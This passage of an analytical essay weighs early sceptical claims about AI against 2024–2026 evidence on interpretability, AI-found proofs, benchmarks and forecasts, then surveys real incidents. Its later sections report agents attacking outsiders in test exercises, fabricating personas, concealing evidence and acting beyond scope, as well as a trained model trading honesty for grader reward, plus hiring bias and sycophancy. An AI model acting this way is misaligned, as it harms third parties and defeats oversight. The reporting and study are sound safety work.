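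Models' abilities have since become much more consistent across tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple questions of 20 kinds, such as reversing a string, reading a chart, following an object through a series of moves and noticing sarcasm. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of the top eleven models solved at least one question in every group.

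Text prediction was a broad task from the start, so a defender can still correctly say that nobody reached general-purpose systems by extending a narrow one. That may explain why the White House's advisers didn't see them coming. But the advisers used their claim about narrow systems to decide what policy could ignore, and for that purpose it doesn't matter how engineers built general-purpose ones.

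### Looking inside the network

Good scores don't show how a system gets its answers. Zysman and Nitzberg thought statistical systems had no general model of the world. Researchers can test part of this claim by looking for such a model inside a network.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The network received only the names of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4", without the board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, it predicted illegal moves only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still almost never predicted an illegal move in games with that opening.

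Li and colleagues then trained a second small network, called a probe, to identify what was on each square from the numbers inside the first network. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% when it was applied to an untrained network. The first network might have contained this information without using it, so they edited its numbers until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The network's predicted moves changed to ones that would be legal on the edited board, even when no real game could produce that board. This is strong evidence that the network had an internal model of the board, which it acquired by learning to predict the next item in a list.

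But Othello is a small world with exact rules. Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a messier result in 2024 with networks trained on directions for New York taxi rides. The networks nearly always gave legal turns, but the street maps implied by their answers contained many roads that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A network can therefore perform very well with a poor internal model, whose flaws go unnoticed until the network has to reroute.

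Both experiments used small networks built for the purpose. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. The model's features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Although it had been trained to predict the next word, the model had learned to choose a later word and write towards it.

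"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a test in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Internal features representing Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced them with the features for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the model had only memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin", the swap would not have produced Sacramento.

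Later that year, Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a running count of the characters in a line, which helps it predict where the line will break. The model receives text in chunks, so it had to learn how many characters each chunk contains. This makes the "strawberry" failures look more like a result of how the model receives text than an inability to count.

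Lindsey and colleagues said these methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that Claude's account of its own arithmetic was wrong. It added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum in one part of the network and working out the last digit in another, but when they asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Asking a model how it reached an answer is therefore a poor way to find out how it actually did so.

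So the claim that statistical training can't produce an internal model of a subject is false. But nobody has shown that any network has a single coherent model of the world, and the taxi experiment is a reason not to infer one from good performance.

### Problems with no answer to copy

It is hard to tell whether a question resembles a model's training data when the data includes much of the internet. Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty, since a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written.

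AI's results in mathematics were modest in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

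By the following summer, people were giving models much harder problems. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had improved a longstanding bound on the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

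The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard some calculations are. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up products that take one number from each row and each column, but in the determinant half of the products get a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant of a big table quickly.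 The conjecture says that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant c. An efficient method would take at most n^k steps, or exp(k log n), for some fixed k. No such method exists, because c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for any k. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which gives a slightly weaker bound but the same conclusion.

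All this refutes the claim that statistical systems can only do well on cases they have seen. A defender's best reply is that the systems solved new problems with old methods, which is partly right. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Aaronson calls the last stage of the VP ≠ VNP proofs "the oldest trick in the book". But human mathematicians also build on old methods, and not every AI proof seems familiar. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher quoted by 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, thought the work on VP ≠ VNP went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

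In October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for most of her career. She wrote that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". She also thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

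There are better reasons to be cautious about what the mathematics implies for other work. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the Riemann proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Mathematics is also unusually good for training because software can check whether a proof is correct. Nobody can check a business plan or a diplomatic strategy that way, so models may be much weaker at them.

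Some philosophers object to the proofs for a different reason. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026) argues that a proof should give people insight, and that these don't. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This is a loss for mathematics, but it concerns our understanding, not the model's. It may be temporary, since Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

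### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Marcus was impressed by failures at things a child could do, and a model that proves theorems might still fail at those. To look for such failures, Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that needed only common sense or ordinary perception and that at least one of five leading models had got wrong in spring 2026. They kept a question only if at least three out of four people solved it, and added three variants with small changes, such as different names or a different layout.

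Every model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that sixteen answers, four drawn at random from the six for each variant, are all correct. Suppose a model always gets three of the variants right and gets the fourth right five times out of six. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the fourth variant, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer. The group therefore scores one third, rather than one, because of a single wrong answer in 24.

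The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% on the strict score, which requires a correct answer on all sixteen tries. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 93.4% to 73.7%, and the weakest model fell from 68.7% to 18.6%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread randomly, its strict score would have been about 70% (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It scored higher because its mistakes were concentrated on the same few questions.

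Deflationists can fairly cite these results. A company that automates a simple job needs it done properly every time, and can't conclude from 98% accuracy on a benchmark that it will be. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle in which Kelly and colleagues had changed the crucial detail. We would expect this behaviour from something that matches patterns.

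But we would expect people to behave this way too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues use this example to argue that a predictable mistake need not show that the ability is missing. Similarly, three out of four human volunteers in Kelly and colleagues' study named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

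Grzankowski and colleagues rely on a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. Someone who makes an addition mistake when tired still knows how to add. Kelly and colleagues' results fit this distinction fairly well. In most groups of four variants where a leading model made a mistake, it got three right every time, and failing one variant was only a weak sign that it would fail another. A model that lacked the ability should have failed all four.

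The distinction between competence and performance can become an excuse, though, because someone who blames every failure on performance can never be wrong about competence. It is a valid defence only when the failure has a specific explanation, such as models processing "strawberry" in chunks rather than letters. Many of the failures in Humanity's First Exam have a specific explanation too, since 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. Letting models reason for longer helped a lot with text but very little with images. When one Google model had less time to reason, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but only three points on vision.

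The human results also qualify the description of the questions as "easy". People working alone answered 91% of the selected questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a first try. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask people the same question six times or test them on the variants, so nobody knows how people would do on the strict score. People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right, and found it easy to count objects, which was harder for models.

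Zysman and Nitzberg's claim that systems work poorly outside their data is therefore not generally true of today's best models, but these models still fail in odd places that can't be predicted from their successes. Brooks made a similar point about inferring competence from performance, and it is the part of the early criticism that has aged best.

### Causes and common sense

Pearl's theorem still holds for systems that only observe, but language models also learn what people have written about causes, as Emre Kıcıman and colleagues showed in 2023. They gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. GPT-4 drew on what people had written about the variables and was right about 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than earlier algorithms, which used the measurements instead of the names. In the same year, Zhijing Jin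 and colleagues told 17 language models which of several unnamed variables were correlated and asked what followed about causes. Without names to draw on, the models scored close to chance. So in 2023 a deflationist could say that models repeated causal knowledge but couldn't work anything out.

That is much harder to maintain now. Jin's task is a kind of deduction with definite rules, and it would be very strange if models that can prove long-open theorems failed at it. Kelly and colleagues' exam gives only indirect evidence, because just six of its 136 groups tested causes or everyday physics. On the wider set of 18 reasoning and language groups, the best models had a strict score of 89%, equivalent to getting 16 of them right every time. The exam contains only questions that some model had failed, so the score probably understates how good models are at ordinary common sense.

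The harder test of Pearl's view is whether a model can run experiments to discover a cause that nobody has written down. Proofs don't test this because they don't require experiments. Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with systems that manipulate symbols. He can point out that Lean is such a system and that the proofs are trustworthy because Lean checked them, although the models wrote the Lean code themselves.

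### Does text give access to meaning?

In their octopus story, Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail to perform reliably in situations its training text didn't cover. This has mostly turned out wrong, since models now handle many situations that no text covers exactly.

The prediction has also become harder to test, because the leading models learn from images as well as text, and developers train many of them further by rewarding successful answers. Bender and Koller said that connecting words to pictures might supply some meaning. These models are most reliable with text and least reliable with pictures. This is a little awkward for Bender and Koller's view, because a model that needed contact with the visible world to use words competently should make more mistakes with text than with pictures.

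The abilities of large language models don't refute the conceptual argument about meaning. If meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, a model could prove every theorem in a textbook and its words might still mean nothing to it. Probes of a network trained on Othello show that the numbers inside it track the board, but a sceptic can say that this tracking doesn't amount to meaning.

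The best replies are also philosophical. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that people often refer to things they have no contact with. Somebody who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other people use the word and can identify the tree. If words get their reference through a community of speakers, a model that learned from that community might refer to elms as well. Bender and Koller could answer that a speaker also has to intend to communicate something. The dispute would then be about whether a model has intentions. Grzankowski and colleagues think it can be reasonable to say that it does, provided we mean something undemanding, like the goals we attribute to animals.

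They are rightly much more cautious about conscious experience, because none of the experiments here bear on whether a model feels anything. Two people could agree about every score and probe result and still disagree about meaning and experience, so a policy that depends on their agreement may never take effect.

### The case for deflation today

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans presented a current version of the deflationary view in Science in March 2025. They argued that we should think of large models as a cultural and social technology, like writing, markets or bureaucracies, rather than as intelligent agents. All of these help people use what other people know. A market price summarises information scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, yet people don't think of the market as a mind. A large model similarly summarises a large amount of human culture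 and lets anybody draw on it.

This view accounts for the mathematics better than the "stochastic parrot" does. A market can produce something new and correct that none of its participants knew, and a technology that combines 50 years of number theory might do the same. The view also raises useful questions that people leave out when they search for machine minds, such as whose work the model draws on, who gets paid, and what happens to a culture when its people increasingly read summaries of it.

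Farrell and colleagues' view has two problems. First, developers no longer train models only on what people have written. A model that practises on problems and is rewarded when software accepts its answer can learn methods that nobody had written down, so "summary" describes a shrinking part of what it does. Second, calling a model a cultural technology sets no limit on its ability, whereas early deflationists said that systems were only statistics and would therefore stay narrow. A system that proved the Riemann hypothesis might still be a cultural technology, so the label can't be used to forecast what a system will be unable to do next year. The label also doesn't rule out a system acting as an agent, since companies connect the same models to software that carries out the models' commands.

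Bender and Alex Hanna are more combative in *The AI Con* (2025). They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and treat "AI" as a marketing term that lumps together unrelated products. They want people to ask what a system takes in, what it produces, how it was evaluated and who benefits from automating the task. That is good advice for a hospital or school considering a purchase. Humanity's First Exam supports it, because a buyer who read only the single-try scores would be misled about how the models compare.

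But the advice is useful because it is about particular products and evidence, and it can lead to the conclusion that a product works. Their broader claim, that the companies' products mostly don't do what the companies say, looked more plausible when the book came out than it does at the end of 2026. By November, a reader who had relied on it to judge what models could do would have been badly surprised. Their case about labour, ownership and who should be responsible for mistakes doesn't depend on that claim, and would be stronger without it.

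### Is general AI still decades away?

In 2016, the White House forecast that general AI would not arrive for "at least decades", which means no earlier than 2036. The forecast can't be confirmed until then, though general AI arriving sooner would refute it. For now, the best we can do is ask whether informed people would still make it.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that defined general AI as a commercial system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters,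 who have unusually good records at predicting events, said 2047.

Multiplying these together gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. So the typical expert still thought general AI would probably take decades, but a one-in-five chance within 13 years is too high for a government to dismiss as science fiction.

Other forecasters expect it far sooner. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development down. They define this as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the panel's standard, so an easier definition doesn't explain the difference.

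An estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, moved them. It found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI's contribution to the research explained roughly 80% of the acceleration. If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and speed it up further. The main question is whether this continues. Progress might instead run into limits that faster research can't remove quickly, such as the supply of chips or the time AI takes to learn jobs for which no automatic marking exists.

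Both groups have made errors. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. When AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) came out in April, one of them expected AI to replace a company's software engineers in mid-2028 and another in mid-2030. By November, their forecasts had turned out to be too slow. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's estimate.

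The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated the pace of AI progress on the one short-term question that could be checked early. The question was how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts were between three and four hours, and a model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The panel also answered before METR's estimate and the autumn's mathematical results, so its next median forecasts may well be for earlier dates.

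People who take the risks of AI seriously also disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before the METR estimate, put the chance of that at around 6%. The short forecasts rely heavily on one estimate for one company, and they could look badly wrong in two years. But the White House based its advice on an expert consensus that general AI was decades away, and that consensus no longer exists.

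| Claim | Source | Verdict in December 2026 | Remaining dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems do not extend to general ones | White House, 2016 | True of the systems it described; wrong as a guide to what would follow | How much further one model's range can grow |
| Systems work poorly on cases unlike their training data | Zysman and Nitzberg, 2020 | False as a general rule; models prove new theorems but still fail some easy questions | Whether the failures reflect missing abilities or inconsistent use of them |
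| Statistical systems have no general model of the world | Zysman and Nitzberg, 2020 | Internal models of particular subjects exist; nobody has shown a coherent general one | How complete and reliable these internal models are |
| Systems that only fit data lack causal reasoning and common sense | Pearl and Marcus, 2018 | Pearl's theorem stands; models trained on text can nevertheless answer many causal and common-sense questions | Whether models can discover unfamiliar causes for themselves |
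| Training on text alone gives no access to meaning | Bender and Koller, 2020 | The predicted failures mostly did not last; experiments cannot settle the conceptual claim | What meaning is, and whether models have intentions |
| General AI is at least decades away | White House, 2016 | Undecided until 2036; no longer a consensus | Whether AI's help with AI research will keep speeding up progress |

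## Which risks appeared?

The political claim was that officials should deal with present uses of AI and leave autonomy risk aside. It relied on a forecast that now looks wrong, but the advice could still have turned out right, because capable systems might have stayed under control while ordinary software kept hurting people. By December 2026, enough has happened to judge both kinds of risk by what the software did, whether it was being tested or was in ordinary use, and what harm followed.

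### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents left the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

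In the worst incident, Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise when it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm.

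This was autonomy risk even though the operators could stop the agent. They shut down every run within an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July and nobody noticed until the 28th.

The test conditions matter a lot here because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, and the public doesn't get these models set up that way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going outside it. AISI doesn't think this mistake fully explains the attacks on outsiders, because the agent sometimes carried them out when it had everything it needed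 to solve the exercise properly.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model had attacked because it thought its targets were fictional, since it had called them "personas" in the original run. They replayed the incident with simulated websites. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked every time, even with all 16 added. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

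So a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", because the clearly invalid arguments they found in Mythos 5's answers all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue. This relies on what the model wrote about itself, and models can be wrong about how they reach their answers, as Claude was about its own arithmetic. The gap between the model's answers and its conduct is firmer evidence, and an examiner who had only asked whether the attack was acceptable would have passed the model.

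Järviniemi and colleagues then wrote 100 simulated exercises to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 did so in at most 1% of runs.

These rates could be too high or too low. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results it received were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet. The newer Claude models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, and they might behave worse when they don't suspect it. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, so its rate is easier to trust.

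Claude had already reached other companies' systems during Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. SecurityWeek reported that 15 third parties installed the package and that the model used it to get into a real security company's systems.

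The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treated the incidents as failures of the test set-up, since the model had relied on what it was told. That's a reasonable defence of what Claude did before it had evidence to the contrary. But when Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions.

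Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It was also reassured that Claude never hid evidence or tried to coordinate with other agents in these four incidents. But in the AISI incident, which that assessment did not cover, Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity, and one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

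Serious cases seem to be rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. But the chance of an incident when a model can reach the internet may be higher than four in 481 million, because in most of those transcripts the model may have had no such access.

Other cases occurred outside cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and working around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cyber incidents.

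Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the oddest example. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached an investigator, but a false lead can waste detectives' time and hurt a grieving family. No attacker or deliberately difficult exercise was involved. Claude was doing roughly what it had been asked to do, but it should have stopped when it reached that page.

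### Working for the grader

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favours finished tasks contributed to Mythos 5's conduct, but they couldn't examine that training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and had better access. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training.

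At those stages, the model attempted tasks, an automated grader scored the results, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers hope this teaches the model to do what they intend, but it could also teach it to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two are impossible to tell apart as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

To separate the influence of the grader's preferences from that of OpenAI's leadership, the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what each preferred. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They reversed these preferences in the other copy's documents. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

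| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at about the same high rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. They did show that its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well, and that this dependence had grown during training. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, some about trivial choices such as the type of quotation marks, though it varied between tests.

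Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 that had received no safety training and that nobody used outside a laboratory, and the beliefs were also artificial. The result is therefore evidence about a cause of autonomy risk. It involved no actual harm and doesn't show how strong the tendency is in products. Some models also recognised this kind of conflict as a test and sided with the users or developers for that reason, which makes the tendency hard to measure in newer systems.

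A deflationist should find this result easy to accept. It suggests that o3 had learned a more general version of the behavior that led the imaginary personnel software to withdraw vacancies. Neither system has to understand what a promise is to behave this way. People who took "it's just fitting a score" seriously had reason to worry, as Russell did, about what a more capable system would do to get a high score.

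### Old prejudices in new models

Experiments on bias in language models usually present two versions of the same material that differ only in a cue to the person's identity. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published one of the best-known examples in Nature in August 2024. They gave five language models, including GPT-4, matched pairs of texts in African American English and standard American English, and asked what the speaker was like. The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", even though some gave fairly positive descriptions when asked openly about Black people.

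Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to make hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They also convicted 69% of defendants who spoke African American English and 62% of the others when all they had about the case was something the defendant had said. Training on human feedback had reduced open prejudice but not hidden prejudice, so anyone who tested only for open prejudice would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

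This is laboratory evidence, much like the experiments on reward-seeking, because no court used these models to convict anyone, and the models are now old. In 2025, Minh Duc Bui and colleagues reported a similar problem in language models, which associated speakers of German dialects with negative traits. The models were more biased when the prompt explicitly labelled someone as a dialect speaker than when it only showed the dialect, the opposite of what Hofmann had found for race. Developers had probably put more work into removing explicit racism than explicit prejudice against speakers of German dialects.

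Hiring is closer to how companies use the technology. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had three document-matching models rank more than 500 real CVs against a similar number of job descriptions, varying the names on the CVs. White-associated names had a statistically significant advantage in 85% of the comparisons by race, and Black-associated names in 9%. These figures measure how often the models showed a preference, not how large it was, though many readers took them to mean that white applicants won 85% of the jobs.

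Jiafu An and colleagues measured the preference in a 2025 study of about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. Five commonly used models scored women slightly higher and Black men slightly lower than similar candidates. The researchers estimated that this could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. That is much smaller than the difference in the invented hiring example, but it matters if thousands of employers buy the same model, because an applicant can't escape it by applying elsewhere.

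Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks then found that the results depend on the prompt. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate worked well. Once they added realistic material, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, this time in favour of Black and female candidates. A 12-point gap passes the four-fifths benchmark when interview rates are high and fails it when they are low. Interviewing 62% of one group and 50% of another gives a ratio of 0.81, which passes, while 32% and 20% give 0.63, which fails.

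Newer models probably show less bias than older ones on tests that mention a person's group or name in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2024 that ChatGPT's answers reflected a harmful stereotype based on the user's name in around one in 1,000 cases with GPT-4o, compared with as many as one in 100 on some tasks with the older GPT-3.5. The company was evaluating its own product, partly with another language model, but a reduction is plausible because developers know these tests and train their models to avoid the faults the tests reveal.

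The hiring results don't show the same steady improvement. The direction of the bias changed between studies and its size changed with the prompt, so a good score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave with an employer's own instructions. Most of this research also used models from 2024 or 2025, well behind those on sale in December 2026.

Many of the ethics guidelines require human oversight, but a person who checks a model's recommendations won't necessarily correct them. In another 2025 experiment, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without biased recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them up to 90% of the time.

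The main American legal test concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its software and getting none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its products discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

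In July 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the complaint alleged that its software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim, and that July she extended the group to people assessed by Workday's HiredScore product. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. The judge did not decide in these rulings whether the software had discriminated.

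The case also shows why harm from bias is hard to count. Mobley knew he had been rejected but not why, and he had to sue to get the evidence. AISI, by comparison, had a transcript of everything its agents did.

### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Some of the worst reported harms involved conversations with chatbots, rather than bias or an agent attacking somebody. Character.AI offered chatbots that play characters, including friends and romantic partners. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to one of them and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google later that year, arguing that the product was dangerous by design. Other families brought similar cases, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in their son's death.

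Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle several of the cases, including Garcia's, so no court decided in those cases whether the chatbot had caused a death. Causation is hard to establish because many young people who use these products heavily were already unhappy.

In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. OpenAI estimated that October that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is around 1.2 million people. The figure shows how often a general-purpose product ends up handling a crisis, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal.

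These cases look more like the video recommender that changed its users' interests than like autonomy risk. The developers didn't intend their chatbots to encourage a teenager's despair, but they could switch the chatbots off or exclude children at any time. OpenAI gave a clear example in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The model learned to agree because people like agreement and OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said this signal weakened the one that had been keeping flattery in check.

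Social critics predicted some of the risks that appeared. Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that readers supply the meaning in a language model's output. A lonely teenager who believes that a chatbot loves him is supplying that meaning himself. In such cases, warning people that the system understands nothing is useful, however capable the system is.

Deliberate misuse is another large category. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, X's chatbot, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. This is not autonomy risk, because the software did what its users asked. Women were often the targets, but a table of selection rates would not reveal this harm.

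### What the comparison shows about the political claim

| Case | Setting | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's July 2026 exercise | Test with internet access on and safeguards off | An attempted attack, which a maintainer stopped |
| Anthropic's four cyber incidents | Tests with internet access by mistake | Unauthorised access to outside systems |
| False police tip | Trial tasks on real websites | A false report that went no further |
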